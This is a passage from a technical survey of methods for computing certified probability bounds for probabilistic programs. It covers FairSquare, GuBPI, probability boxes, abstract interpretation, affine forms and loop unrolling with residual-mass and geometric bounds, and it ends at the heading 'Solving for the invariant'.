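A solver may return any solution, including a single point, which has no volume. If it returned only points, the lower bound would stay at 0. To prevent this, FairSquare approximates each probability density by a step function, whose area the solver can handle with linear arithmetic. FairSquare first searches for boxes with a large area under the step function in every dimension, and lowers the area requirement when none are left. The approximation only guides the search, and the bounds use the true probability of each box, so a poor step function makes the tool slower but does not make its answer wrong. Albarghouthi and colleagues prove that the bounds converge to the true value if the step functions eventually cover the whole space. They call the boxes samples, but the bounds do not depend on chance.

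In a small example, the hiring program uses the ranking of an applicant's college and their years of experience, but not their ethnicity. Members of the minority tend to have attended lower-ranked colleges. FairSquare proved that the ratio of hiring rates was below 0.9. When the researchers changed the program to give experience five times as much weight, FairSquare proved that the ratio was above 0.9.

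The evaluation of FairSquare also covered decision trees, support vector machines and small neural networks trained on income data, each with three models of the population. FairSquare settled 32 of these 39 problems, proving the program fair in 21 and unfair in 11. A third of the problems were easy in one respect, because their population model made all the attributes independent, which makes every program fair. On the largest support vector machine and the largest neural network, FairSquare timed out after 15 minutes. In one case it had narrowed the ratio only to between 0.03 and 674.7.

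Slanted boundaries were again the main difficulty. A decision tree usually compares one variable with a constant, which gives boundaries parallel to the axes, but the other models compare weighted sums of variables. The 2013 tool's bounds on such programs were often too loose for a proof. FairSquare did better because it keeps looking for boxes until the proof succeeds or time runs out.

### Slicing polyhedra

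GuBPI can measure the polyhedra directly. If the conditions and weights on a path are linear, the path's contribution is the integral of a polynomial over a polyhedron, which LattE can in principle compute exactly. Beutner and colleagues tried this and found that it didn't scale to interesting programs. GuBPI instead cuts the polyhedron into slices on which each weight varies only a little. It multiplies each slice's volume by the smallest weight on the slice and adds up the products to get a lower bound, then does the same with the largest weight to get an upper bound.

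On the pedestrian's path above, she has walked α₂ + α₄ km after two steps, and the rest of her walk has an unknown length between 0 and ∞. The weight depends on the draws only through α₂ + α₄, so GuBPI splits the range of this sum into equal intervals instead of splitting the individual draws. In one slice, she has already walked 1.4 to 1.5 km. Her total distance is then at least 1.4 km, so the density of a reading of 1.1 km is at most 0.044. The slice has volume 0.0104, so it adds at most 0.0005 to the upper bound on the normalising constant.

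A hundred slices of the sum replace the million boxes we would get by cutting α₁, α₂ and α₄ into a hundred intervals each. Measuring a slice takes more work than measuring a box, but Beutner and colleagues report that slicing is usually better when it applies. For nonlinear weights, such as the normal density here, GuBPI slices the linear expressions inside them and uses interval arithmetic for the rest.

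### The cost of volumes and paths

Volumes are easy to compute in two or three dimensions, but programs can have many draws. Suppose a path has the single condition a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ b, with positive coefficients. A standard formula gives its volume as

1/(n! · a₁ ⋯ aₙ) · Σ (−1)^|v| · max(0, b − a · v)ⁿ

where v goes through all the corners of the unit cube and |v| is the number of ones in v. For the triangle event, only the corner (0, 0) contributes, and the result is (1/2)²/2 = 1/8. With 40 draws and different coefficients, the sum can have 2⁴⁰ terms, about a trillion. There are shortcuts for special cases, for instance when all the coefficients are equal, but Albarghouthi and colleagues cite a proof that computing the volume of a polyhedron is #P-hard in general, like exact inference for Boolean programs.

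Randomised algorithms can approximate these volumes in polynomial time, but as Albarghouthi and colleagues note, such approximations can prove facts only with high probability, so a tool that relies on them doesn't return certified bounds. Neither does a tool that estimates a probability from a random sample of paths, as Filieri, Păsăreanu and colleagues do in *Statistical Symbolic Execution with Informed Sampling*. The 2013 tool can select paths at random and still return certified bounds because it then bounds the probability of every path it selects.

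Even if computing volumes took no time, there could be too many paths to enumerate, a problem known as path explosion. Thirty consecutive if-statements can produce 2³⁰ paths, about a billion, without any loop. In the walk, every path condition is a box with an obvious volume, but it takes about 82,500 paths to bring the unexplored probability below 1/1000. At that point, allowing two more steps multiplies the number of new paths by about 3.5 and removes only a third of the remaining unexplored probability. Most of this work is repetitive, since thousands of paths reach the same position after the same number of steps and have the same possible continuations.

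Programs with many paths are particularly hard for GuBPI because it can't skip unlikely paths. It could not list all the paths of one loop-free benchmark, example-ckd-epi, in a reasonable time, and Beutner and colleagues acknowledge that the 2013 tool handles such programs much better. *Static Posterior Inference of Bayesian Probabilistic Programming via Polynomial Solving* (2023) criticizes GuBPI on the same grounds for unrolling recursion one call at a time.

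### When certified intervals disagree

Beutner and colleagues ran GuBPI on 18 queries from the 2013 benchmark collection and compared its bounds with those of the older tool. GuBPI was slower on 14 of them, taking up to 124 seconds when the older tool never needed more than about 10. But its interval was narrower every time, and on 16 queries the gap was at most 0.0015. These are some of the results:

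| Query | Sankaranarayanan and colleagues | GuBPI |
|---|---|---|
| tug-of-war, Q1 | [0.6126, 0.6227] | [0.6134, 0.6135] |
| ex-cart, Q3 | [0.0000, 0.1150] | [0.0000, 0.0001] |
| ex-fig6, Q4 | [0.4400, 3.0956] | [0.8682, 0.9666] |
| ex-book-s, Q1 | [0.6633, 0.7234] | [0.7417, 0.7418] |
| ex-book-s, Q2 | [0.3365, 0.3848] | [0.4137, 0.4138] |
| ex-ckd-epi-s, Q1 | [0.5515, 0.5632] | [0.0003, 0.0004] |
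| ex-ckd-epi-s, Q2 | [0.3019, 0.3149] | [0.0003, 0.0004] |

If the event in the third ex-cart query were harmful and the safety threshold for its probability were 10⁻³, GuBPI's bound would prove that the program meets the threshold, but the older tool's bound would not. On ex-fig6, GuBPI's interval is still almost 0.1 wide, while the older tool's upper bound of 3.0956 is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

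The last four rows are more worrying because the two tools' intervals don't overlap. Both intervals are supposed to contain the true probability, so at least one in each pair must be wrong for the program being analyzed. Beutner and colleagues simulated the programs a million times to check the contradictions they had marked. The results fell within GuBPI's bounds and outside the older tool's.

This is strong evidence against the older intervals. On the second ex-book-s query, the standard error of such a simulation is about 0.0005, and GuBPI's answer is nearly 60 standard errors above the older upper bound. The evidence for GuBPI's own interval is weaker, because that interval is only 0.0001 wide, too narrow for the simulation to check. The simulation also used a version of the program written for another system, Anglican. If someone misread the original benchmark when translating it, GuBPI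 and the simulation could agree on a probability that is wrong for the original program.

Neither possibility contradicts the theorems. A soundness theorem guarantees that the method gives correct bounds for the program it receives, but not that the code implements the method correctly or that the user entered the right program. Rounding errors in the volume calculations can also make the bounds wrong, though they could hardly turn 0.0004 into 0.55. In this case, an ordinary simulation revealed the error, although simulation doesn't give guaranteed bounds.

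## Propagating bounds on whole distributions

The number of boxes or paths grows quickly because each one follows complete runs, even when many runs arrive at nearly the same values. Another approach goes through the program one statement at a time. After each statement, it keeps bounds on the distribution of the variables' current values, so it can merge runs that have reached similar values. It can also handle inputs whose distribution the programmer knows only roughly, such as a sensor reading whose error has a known range but an unknown distribution within it.

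### P-boxes and lists of intervals

The cumulative distribution function (CDF) of a variable gives, for each number z, the probability that the variable is at most z. A probability box, or p-box, is a pair of CDFs, one never above the other, that encloses every distribution whose CDF lies between them. Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues (2003) trace the idea to Downs and Williamson's *Probabilistic arithmetic. I* (1990) in their report for Sandia National Laboratories, *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures*.

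A Dempster–Shafer structure is a list of intervals, each with a probability mass, and the masses add up to 1. An interval's mass lies somewhere inside it, but the list doesn't specify where. The intervals may overlap. One of the examples from Ferson and colleagues is

[1, 3] with mass 1/2, [2, 4] with mass 1/2.

The bounds on an event's probability follow the same rules as for interval traces, with masses in place of volumes. For the event that the variable is at most 3, the lower bound is the mass of [1, 3], which lies entirely inside the event. The upper bound adds the mass of [2, 4], which lies partly inside. The probability is therefore between 1/2 and 1.

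Bounding the probability of "at most z" for every z turns the list of intervals and masses into a p-box. The upper CDF rises by each interval's mass at the interval's left end, and the lower CDF rises by the same amount at the right end. To convert a p-box into such a list, we cut it into horizontal strips. Each strip gives an interval from the upper CDF on the left to the lower CDF on the right, with the strip's height as its mass. If the CDFs are smooth curves, Ferson and colleagues use 100 strips of mass 0.01. Rounding the ends of the intervals outwards keeps the result correct.

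Converting a list into a p-box can lose information. Ferson and colleagues point out that the list [1, 4], [2, 3], also with masses of 1/2, has the same p-box as the earlier list, because both have left ends 1 and 2 and right ends 3 and 4. But the new list implies that the variable is between 2 and 3 with probability at least 1/2, while the earlier list gives a lower bound of 0. Cutting the p-box into strips returns the earlier list, even if we started with the new one.

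A p-box can also represent partial knowledge. Suppose we know only that a quantity lies between 0 and 10 and has mean 4. The probability p that it is at most 2 is largest when all of that probability is at 2 and the rest is at 10. The mean then requires 2p + 10(1 − p) = 4, so p is at most 3/4. Repeating this for other values gives the narrowest p-box that contains every distribution with this range and mean. It also contains distributions with other means, because two CDFs can't specify the mean exactly.

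The output of such a calculation is certified only if the input p-boxes contain the input distributions. Ferson and colleagues cite psychological research in which people gave ranges they were 98% sure contained the true value, but 20 to 45% of the ranges missed it. They also describe p-boxes calculated from measurements, but some of these enclose the true distribution only with a stated confidence, such as 95%.

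### Arithmetic with independent inputs

To add two independent variables, we add each interval in one list to each interval in the other and multiply the two intervals' masses. In an example from Ferson and colleagues, one list begins with [11.0, 15.0] and the other with [10, 11.4], both with mass 0.01. Their sum is [21, 26.4], with mass 0.0001. Two lists of 100 intervals give 10,000 intervals, which the method condenses back to 100 in a way that can only widen the bounds.

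For the triangle event, we can represent x and y each by ten intervals of width 0.1 and mass 0.1. This gives 100 pairs of intervals, one for each cell of the 10 by 10 grid. Merging the pairs with the same sum leaves 19 intervals: [0, 0.2], [0.1, 0.3] and so on up to [1.8, 2]. Their masses rise from 0.01 to 0.10 and fall back to 0.01.

Merging helps much more when there are more draws. Without merging, ten draws with ten intervals each would need 10¹⁰ boxes. If we add the draws one at a time and merge after each addition, the final list has only 91 intervals. However, each has width 1, ten times the width of the original intervals, so the list gives little information about where the sum lies within an interval of that width.

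This kind of addition is valid only if the two variables are independent. If a program computes x − x, the answer is always 0, but the rule for independent variables treats the two copies of x as unrelated. With ten intervals for x, 36 of the 100 pairs give a difference of at least 0.1, so the rule would give a false lower bound of 0.36 on the probability that x − x is at least 0.1. Interval traces use the same interval for both copies, so their bounds on x − x are too wide but still correct. Ferson and colleagues recommend rewriting formulas so that no variable appears twice, or treating the copies as perfectly correlated.

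### Arithmetic with unknown dependence

If we don't know how two variables are related, we need bounds that hold for every possible relationship. Suppose events A and B have probabilities a and b. They can't both happen more often than the rarer of them happens, so P(A and B) is at most the smaller of a and b. At least one of them happens with probability a + b − P(A and B), since a + b counts the cases where both happen twice. This can't exceed 1, so P(A and B) is at least a + b − 1. Together with the corresponding bounds for "A or B", these are the Fréchet bounds:

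max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(a, b)

max(a, b) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, a + b).

Both extremes are possible. Suppose u is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and A happens when u ≤ a. If B happens when u ≤ b, the two events overlap as much as they can, because the rarer event never happens without the other. If B happens when u > 1 − b, they overlap as little as they can.

Suppose two components each fail with probability 10⁻⁵. If the failures are independent, both fail with probability 10⁻¹⁰. If nothing is known about their dependence, the probability that both fail can be anywhere between 0 and 10⁻⁵. It equals 10⁻⁵ if, for example, both components fail exactly when a shared power supply fails. The system therefore meets a harm threshold of 10⁻⁹ if the failures are assumed to be independent, but without that assumption the upper bound is 10,000 times the threshold.

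The same bounds apply to sums. In the triangle event, x + y ≤ 1/2, so for any t between 0 and 1/2, x ≤ t or y ≤ 1/2 − t, since otherwise the sum would be larger than 1/2. These two events have probabilities t and 1/2 − t, which add up to 1/2, so the triangle event has probability at most 1/2. The lower Fréchet bound is 0. The probability is therefore between 0 and 1/2 if x and y can depend on each other in any way, and exactly 1/8 if they are independent.

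Neither end of this range can be improved. If y = 1 − x, the sum is always 1 and the event never happens. If y = 1/2 − x when x ≤ 1/2, and y = x otherwise, then y is still uniform between 0 and 1, but the sum is exactly 1/2 half the time. Narrowing the range therefore requires information about how x and y depend on each other, which finer intervals don't provide.

Applying this argument to every possible total gives a p-box for the sum. Ferson and colleagues credit Downs and Williamson with an algorithm that does this for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and gives the best possible bounds for any single operation. The bounds for a chain of operations are also the best possible as long as no variable appears more than once. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) builds its p-boxes from whatever is known about each input,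 such as its range, mean or some quantiles.

### An assignment, a branch and a join

Risk analysts usually apply these rules to a fixed formula. A program also has branches, so a method for programs must split a distribution and recombine the parts.

*Abstract interpretation of probabilistic semantics* (Monniaux, 2000) gives rules for propagating bounds on whole distributions. Abstract interpretation analyses programs by replacing the exact set of possible states with a larger set that is easier to compute. Ordinary versions can't distinguish an unlikely state from a likely one. Monniaux's motivating example is a photocopier with several redundant sensors. Some combination of sensor failures can always mislead its control program, so the useful question is how probable such a combination is.

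His method keeps a list of sets, such as intervals, each with the largest probability mass it may contain. To bound the probability of an event, it adds the masses of all the sets that meet the event. The triangle event can show how the rules work:

```
x := uniform(0, 1)
y := uniform(0, 1)
s := x + y
if s ≤ 1/2 then s := 0
return s
```

The program returns 0 with probability 1/8. If we split each draw into ten intervals and keep only the variable s, the assignment `s := x + y` gives the 19 intervals above. This step already loses some precision, because the list no longer records which values of x go with which values of s. If a later line tested whether s ≥ x, which is always true, the analysis couldn't confirm it.

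At the branch, the analysis cuts each interval at 1/2. The first four intervals lie at or below 1/2 and have a total mass of 0.10. The fifth, [0.4, 0.6], has mass 0.05 and is split into [0.4, 0.5] and [0.5, 0.6]. All of its mass could be on either side, so each piece has a maximum mass of 0.05. The sixth, [0.5, 0.7], meets the condition only at the point 0.5, but all of its 0.06 mass might be at that point, so it also counts on both sides. The grid calculation could ignore such cases because a corner has no area, but this analysis can't, because its list contains only intervals and masses. The maximum masses add up to 0.21 on the "then" side and 0.90 on the "else" side.

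The assignment `s := 0` moves all the mass in the "then" branch to 0. Where the two branches meet again, the join combines their lists into the value 0, with a maximum mass of 0.21, and 15 intervals above 0, whose maximum masses add up to 0.90. The probability of returning 0 is therefore at most 0.21. Because this program always stops, that probability is also at least 1 − 0.90 = 0.10.

The masses on the joined list add up to 1.11. The total can exceed 1 because each mass is only a maximum, but every branch that cuts intervals increases it further. Joins also make the list longer, and each random draw multiplies its length by the number of intervals used for the draw. To shorten the list, Monniaux suggests merging sets that are close together, such as [0, 2] and [1, 3], but this loses more information about where the mass is.

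Monniaux tested the method on the sum of four uniform draws between −1 and 1. If each draw's range is divided into ten intervals, the intervals for the sum are 0.8 wide. A direct count with his rules gives an upper bound of 0.26 on the probability that the sum is between 0 and 0.2, compared with a true value of 0.066. For the wider range from 0 to 1, the bound is 0.47 and the true value is 0.30. With 100 intervals per draw, the bound for the narrow range falls to 0.086. He says the method represents masses quite exactly but loses precision about their location. This is a disadvantage for safety analysis if the harmful outcomes occupy a small range next to a much more probable one.

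Each iteration of a loop can add new sets to the list. Monniaux therefore looks for a list that remains valid after any further iteration, and uses widening to ensure that the search terminates, as GuBPI does for its interval types. He describes designing good widening rules as a matter of experiment.

### Keeping track of dependence

In *Static Analysis of Programs with Imprecise Probabilistic Inputs*, Adje, Bouissou and colleagues (2013) wanted to analyse software that processes sensor readings, where both the distribution of the inputs and the dependence between them may be uncertain. They found that p-boxes alone were too imprecise, because two variables calculated from the same inputs are no longer independent, and allowing for every possible dependence makes the bounds very wide.

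Their solution is to write each variable as a linear formula, called a probabilistic affine form:

x = α₀ + α₁ε₁ + … + αₙεₙ + β₁η₁ + … + βₘηₘ

The ε and η symbols are random quantities between −1 and 1, each with its own Dempster–Shafer structure. The ε symbols stand for independent inputs, and the η symbols for quantities whose dependence on the others is unknown. To bound x, the analysis adds the ε terms using the rule for independent variables and the η terms using the rule for unknown dependence.

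Variables calculated from the same input share its symbol, so common terms can cancel. For example, a uniform draw between 0 and 1 is 1/2 + ε₁/2, and subtracting it from itself gives exactly 0. In one of the paper's examples, x₁ = 1 + ε₁ − η₁ and x₂ = −ε₁/2 + η₁/4, with η₁ between −0.1 and 0.1. The combination x₁ + 2x₂ equals 1 − η₁/2, which lies between 0.95 and 1.05. From the separate ranges of x₁ and x₂ alone, we could conclude only that it lies between −1.15 and 3.15.

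The product of two affine forms is not linear, so the analysis replaces the nonlinear part with a new η symbol. At a join, it keeps the part of each symbol's coefficient that the two branches have in common and puts the differences into a new η symbol. In programs with many products or joins, the analysis therefore gradually loses the information about dependence that made it precise.

Adje and colleagues' definition of the join also has a fault. When the combined masses add up to more than 1, their rule divides each mass by the total. For the triangle program, this would turn the joined list's 0.21 into 0.21/1.11, or about 0.19. Because the new masses add up to 1, they are exact probabilities rather than maximums, so the structure would imply that the program returns 0 with probability about 0.19, when the true value is 0.125. The paper states a correctness theorem for the whole analysis,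 but its main text proves only the case of assignments and describes the other cases as similar. Keeping the masses as maximums, as Monniaux does, avoids the problem.

The main experiment used a digital filter, a loop that calculates each output from recent inputs and outputs. The inputs were uniform between −A and A, where A could be anything up to 0.2 and could change from one input to the next. Adje and colleagues unrolled 100 iterations, which avoided joins, and got a p-box that contained all the simulated output distributions. This output p-box was much wider than the spread of those distributions, partly because the p-box for the inputs also contains many non-uniform distributions. When they simulated some of these too, the output p-box was only about twice as wide as the spread of the results.

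*Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation* (Cousot and Monerau, 2012) takes a more general approach. It separates a program's random choices from the rest of its behaviour so that existing analyses of ordinary programs can be reused. According to Adje and colleagues, this framework represents each distribution by a procedure that turns coin flips into values. Analysing a program with a normally distributed input would therefore require deriving precise facts about such a procedure, whereas a p-box can enclose the distribution directly.

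Programs with many inputs are also difficult to analyze because, even with affine forms, the analysis has to combine long lists of intervals. In *Uncertainty Propagation using Probabilistic Affine Forms and Concentration of Measure Inequalities*, Bouissou, Goubault and colleagues (2016) use affine forms for programs without branches or loops. They then apply concentration inequalities, which limit the probability that a combination of independent quantities is far from its mean, to bound the probability of violating an assertion without dividing the inputs into intervals. In later work, *Reasoning about Uncertainties in Discrete-Time Dynamical Systems using Polynomial Forms*, Sankaranarayanan, Chou and colleagues extend the approach by replacing the linear formulas with polynomials to follow a system's state over time.

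### Bounding what an attacker can learn

The analyses so far don't use observations to update a distribution. In *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge-based Security Policies using Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation*, Mardziel, Magill and colleagues (2013) needed a method that does, because they considered a system that answers questions about secret data, such as a person's date of birth. The system models what a questioner could have inferred from earlier answers, and rejects a question if any possible answer could raise the questioner's knowledge of the secret above a set threshold. It has to consider every possible answer because rejecting a question only when the true answer is revealing would itself give information away.

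An upper bound on the posterior probability of the most likely secret is enough. Calderón Trilla, Hicks and colleagues point out in *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation* that approximate inference can underestimate what an attacker knows.

Mardziel and colleagues represent the attacker's distribution by probabilistic polyhedra. Each is a polyhedron containing possible values of the secret, with upper and lower bounds on the number of possible values, the probability of each, and their total probability. These probabilities are unnormalised, so we can remove the values incompatible with an observed answer and normalise only at the end. Dividing the largest possible unnormalised probability of a single value by the smallest possible total gives an upper bound on the largest posterior probability.

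For example, suppose the secret is one of 100 equally likely numbers and an answer rules out all but 10, so each remaining number has a posterior probability of 1/10. If the analysis can establish only that between 5 and 20 numbers remain, the total unnormalised probability is at least 5 × 0.01 = 0.05, and the upper bound on the posterior is 0.01/0.05 = 0.2. With a threshold of 0.15, the system would reject a question that is safe. Raising the lower bound on the number remaining from 5 to 8 would reduce the upper bound on the posterior to 0.125, and the system could answer.

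A few large polyhedra are faster to process than many small ones but give looser bounds. An earlier version of the work, *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge-based Security Policies* (2011), reports that the method handles several useful kinds of question efficiently and scales far better than a more standard implementation based on sampling.

*What's the Over/Under?* (2018) adds two ways to tighten the bounds. The first is sampling, which revises the bounds using randomly chosen values. The paper's theorem for this method guarantees that the revised polyhedron contains the true distribution "with confidence ω", where ω is less than 1, so the result is no longer a certified bound. The chance of error can also accumulate over a series of questions. If ω is 0.99 and the system revises its bounds independently for ten questions, the probability that at least one of the bounds is wrong is at most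 0.1, by the Fréchet bound for "A or B" extended to ten events.

The second way keeps the guarantee. It uses concolic execution, in which the tool runs the program on one possible secret and records the path condition. The tool can then add every secret that satisfies this condition to the lower count. As in the 2013 tool by Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, a random choice here affects only how tight the bounds are.

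## Unrolling loops and bounding what remains

Monniaux's analysis has to find a list of sets that stays valid however often a loop repeats. A more direct approach follows the loop exactly for a fixed number of iterations and then accounts for the runs still inside it. This approach suits programs whose variables are whole numbers, because a computer can store the exact probability of every combination of values reached so far.

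Unrolling replaces a loop by copies of its body, each with its own test of the loop condition, followed by the loop itself. After one unrolling, the walk's loop looks like this:

```
if 0 < position < 20:
    take one step
    while 0 < position < 20: take one step
```

The new program means the same as the old one, and we can unroll the loop that remains as often as we like.

### Lower bounds from finished runs

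To get a lower bound, we replace the remaining loop with one that never ends. Runs that reach it contribute nothing, so the probability we compute for an event counts only runs that finish and can't exceed the true probability. Zaiser and colleagues prove that these lower bounds rise towards the true values as the number of unrolled copies grows. The theorem holds for every program in their language, including those with nested loops and those that sometimes run forever.

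For the walk, the calculation tracks only the probabilities of the 19 positions between the barriers and the total probabilities of having stopped at 0 and at 20. Unrolling merges all runs that are at the same position after the same number of steps, so it covers the first 23 steps with 23 updates of this list, whereas path enumeration needed about 82,500 paths.

The shortest harmful run takes 19 steps, all upwards, and has probability (1/4)¹⁹, or about 3.6 × 10⁻¹². The lower bound on the probability of harm is therefore 0 until step 19. By step 27 it reaches 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰, which proves that the walk exceeds a harm threshold of 10⁻¹⁰.

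*Bounded Model Checking for Probabilistic Programs* (Jansen, Dehnert and colleagues, 2016) presents an earlier version of this idea. Model checkers verify properties of a system by exploring its possible states, and probabilistic ones work efficiently only on finite systems. A program with a loop can have infinitely many states, so the paper's tool builds the state graph piece by piece. It adds a million states, uses a model checker to compute the probability of the event in the part built so far, and repeats this until the probability exceeds a given threshold. Programs may also contain choices without probabilities, such as an unknown scheduler's decisions, and the bound then has to hold for every way of making them.

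Adding states can only increase the computed probability, so the tool can prove that a probability is at least some number or that it exceeds an upper limit. To prove that a probability stays within an upper limit, the tool must build the whole graph, which is impossible if the graph is infinite. This is a problem for safety, where the usual task is to prove that the probability of harm stays below a threshold.

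Jansen and colleagues tested whether the tool could establish a lower bound of 90% of the true value on each of 21 probability queries. It succeeded on 17, but on the other four the lower bound was still 0 after an hour. One of these four queries was for the probability that a collector who receives one of ten coupons at random in each round has all ten after ten rounds. This probability is 10!/10¹⁰, or about 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ (the paper prints 3.6 × 10⁻⁵, apparently a misprint). The tool found no successful run in that hour. The researchers suggest that a search directed towards the queried event might do much better.

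### Residual mass

An upper bound has to allow for whatever the unfinished runs might still do. The simplest way is to assume the worst and count all of them towards the event. Zaiser and colleagues call the probability of these runs the residual mass, R. Write low(U) for the lower bound on the unnormalised probability of an event U. Then

R = 1 − low(all outcomes)

low(U) ≤ μ(U) ≤ low(U) + R

where "all outcomes" includes runs that ended because an observation failed. These runs are finished and can't end in U later, so they don't belong in the residual mass.

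The proof relies only on the fact that running a program never increases the total probability. If the remaining loop starts with probability R, its results have total probability at most R, however they are distributed. This bound fails for continuous evidence, whose weights can exceed 1, so Zaiser and colleagues allow only yes-or-no observations.

They illustrate the method with the die game. After three unrollings, the finished runs are:

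| Outcome | Lower bound | Upper bound | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| An odd throw (failed observation) | 2/3 | 7/9 | 3/4 |
| A 6 on the first throw | 1/6 | 5/18 | 1/6 |
| A 6 on the second throw, after a 2 or 4 | 1/18 | 1/6 | 1/18 |

The lower bounds add up to 8/9, so the residual mass is 1/9, and each upper bound is the lower bound plus 1/9. Although there are three copies of the loop body, only two throws count towards the lower bounds, because the results of the third copy pass into the remaining loop. The lower bounds are computed as if that loop never ended, even for runs that are about to leave it.

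The lower bounds for one and two throws are exact, because a run that has reached its third throw can't end with only one or two. The method doesn't use this, and adds the whole residual mass to every outcome. But each further copy divides the residual mass by three, so 20 copies reduce it to 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Zaiser and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had described this idea before. But the 2013 tool by Sankaranarayanan and colleagues does much the same with paths, adding the probability of all unexplored paths to its upper bound. The newer method applies the idea to whole distributions, merges runs that reach the same state, and handles observations.

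### How many unrollings the walk needs

If a program terminates almost surely, the residual mass shrinks to zero and the bounds converge. The number of copies needed depends on how quickly runs leave the loop.

For the walk, the probability of still being between the barriers after n steps is at most 0.866ⁿ, where 0.866 is 2√(¼ × ¾). To prove that harm has probability below 10⁻⁹, it is enough to bring the residual mass below 4.26 × 10⁻¹⁰, because the probability of harm found so far never exceeds the true value, 5.74 × 10⁻¹⁰. 0.866ⁿ first falls below this threshold at n = 150, so about 150 unrollings are enough.

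The method doesn't need this estimate, because it computes the residual mass exactly. Updating the 19 probabilities step by step brings the upper bound below 10⁻⁹ after 111 steps, to about 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. A computer can do these roughly 2,000 small updates almost instantly.

The residual mass shrinks much more slowly in other loops. If we remove the barrier at 20 and make upward and downward steps equally likely, the walk still reaches 0 with probability 1, but the probability of not having reached it after n steps is about √(2/(πn)). Reducing the residual mass to 10⁻³ then takes about 640,000 steps, and reducing it to 10⁻⁹ takes about 6 × 10¹⁷. The convergence theorem also covers this program, but it gives no useful bound at that level.

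If the program runs forever with positive probability, the gap between the bounds never closes. When the walk without an upper barrier moves up with probability 3/4, it reaches 0 from position 1 with probability only 1/3. The lower bound converges to 1/3 and the residual mass to 2/3. The upper bound stays at 1 because it counts the endless runs as if they might still reach 0, which is safe but uninformative.

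Even so, computing the residual mass is better than cutting the loop off and hoping the result is accurate. Torres-Ruiz and colleagues discuss this difficulty for random processes that repeat forever and settle into a stable distribution. Comparing successive iterations does not reliably show how close a process is to that distribution, because some processes barely approach it for a long time and then do so abruptly. The residual mass can't help either, because processes that repeat forever have no finished runs to count. Torres-Ruiz and colleagues instead extend Dice to compute the limit exactly, which is possible because Dice programs have finitely many states.

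### Contraction invariants

Adding a fixed allowance for unfinished runs can't bound an expected value from above. Even if those runs have a total probability of only 10⁻⁹, they might end with a value of 10¹², which would add 1,000 to the expected value. To exclude this, we need to know how the remaining probability is distributed.

In a short workshop paper, Zaiser, Murawski and Ong (2024), in *Guaranteed Bounds for Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops via Generating Functions*, proposed to search for an invariant of a fixed shape by solving polynomial inequalities. The full paper develops this into what it calls geometric bounds. They rest on a contraction invariant, a list ν that gives every state a non-negative number and meets two conditions:

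1. In every state, ν is at least as large as the probability with which the loop starts there.
2. If we run the loop body once on the part of ν that satisfies the loop condition, the result is at most c · ν in every state, for some c below 1.

The numbers in ν can add up to more than 1, because ν is only an upper bound. By the second condition, the distribution at the start of the second iteration is at most c · ν, at the start of the third at most c² · ν, and so on. Each time, only the states in which the loop condition is false contribute to the loop's output. Adding up all the iterations gives

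output ≤ (1 + c + c² + …) · ν_exit = ν_exit / (1 − c)

where ν_exit is the part of ν on states that leave the loop.

The initial distribution itself almost never meets the second condition. The walk starts at position 1 with certainty, and after one step it is at 0 or 2, where the initial distribution is zero. So we have to spread some probability over the other positions in advance. For example, let ν(i) = 0.35^(i−1) for positions 1 to 19. One step brings to position i a quarter of the mass at i − 1 and three quarters of the mass at i + 1. Relative to ν(i), that is at most

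1/(4 × 0.35) + ¾ × 0.35 ≈ 0.977

so c = 0.977 works between the barriers. The harmful position 20 receives a quarter of ν(19), so we set ν(20) = ν(19)/(4c), and choose ν(0) in the same way. The bound on the probability of harm is then ν(20)/(1 − c), or about 7 × 10⁻⁸.

This bound is about 120 times the true value, but it proves that harm is below 10⁻⁷ without any unrolling. The residual mass method needs 77 steps to prove the same. Combining the two methods works better than either alone. If we follow the walk exactly for 73 steps and apply an invariant with ratio 0.45 instead of 0.35 to what remains, a similar calculation gives a bound just below 10⁻⁹.

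### Eventually geometric distributions

The walk has only 21 positions, so a finite list describes ν. Many loops have variables without an upper limit, and a tool then needs a compact pattern for infinitely many numbers. Zaiser and colleagues use eventually geometric distributions. For a single variable, these have a block of freely chosen masses P₀, …, P_d, after which each mass is α times the one before:

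mass at n = Pₙ for n ≤ d, and P_d · α^(n−d) for n > d

The decay rate α is below 1. With several variables, each has its own decay rate, and the factors multiply outside the initial block. As with ν, the masses need not add up to 1.

The free block is necessary because programs shift values. Adding 1 to a geometrically distributed variable leaves zero probability at 0, which a purely geometric pattern can't represent exactly. Where two branches meet, the analysis has to add two such distributions. If their decay rates differ, the sum usually doesn't have this form, so the analysis uses an upper bound whose decay rate is at least the larger of the two.

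Here is one of the paper's examples, a counter that increases until a coin shows tails:

```
X := 0
while flip(1/2):
    X := X + 1
```

The final value is n with probability (1/2)ⁿ⁺¹, and its expected value is 1. Try the invariant ν(n) = αⁿ. One iteration keeps half of this mass and moves it up by one, so the mass at n becomes ½ · αⁿ⁻¹. This is at most c · αⁿ exactly when c · α ≥ 1/2. Since half of ν leaves the loop in each iteration, the bound on the final distribution is

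P(X = n) ≤ αⁿ / (2(1 − c))

and the bound on the expected value is α / (2(1 − c)(1 − α)²).

Both α and 1/(1 − c) should be small, but the condition c · α ≥ 1/2 limits how small they can be together. The lowest bound on the expected value is about 11.09, at α ≈ 0.618 and c ≈ 0.809. The bound on the probabilities is loose even for small values of X. For X = 0 it is 2.6, while the true probability is 1/2.

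Choosing α = 0.51 instead gives the bound 25.5 × 0.51ⁿ, which is useless for n near 0 but better for large n. At n = 20, it is 3.6 × 10⁻⁵, about a fifth of what the first choice gives, while the true probability is 4.8 × 10⁻⁷. The user therefore has to say which quantity the tool should optimise.

Unrolling removes most of the looseness in the bounds, because it computes the first iterations exactly and leaves only the rest for the invariant to cover. With 50 unrollings, the upper bound on the counter's expected value falls from 11.09 to 1.000037. Zaiser and colleagues prove that the error shrinks exponentially with the number of unrollings whenever a geometric bound exists. The theorem covers probabilities and expected values but not the decay rate, which unrolling usually leaves unchanged.

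### Solving for the invariant

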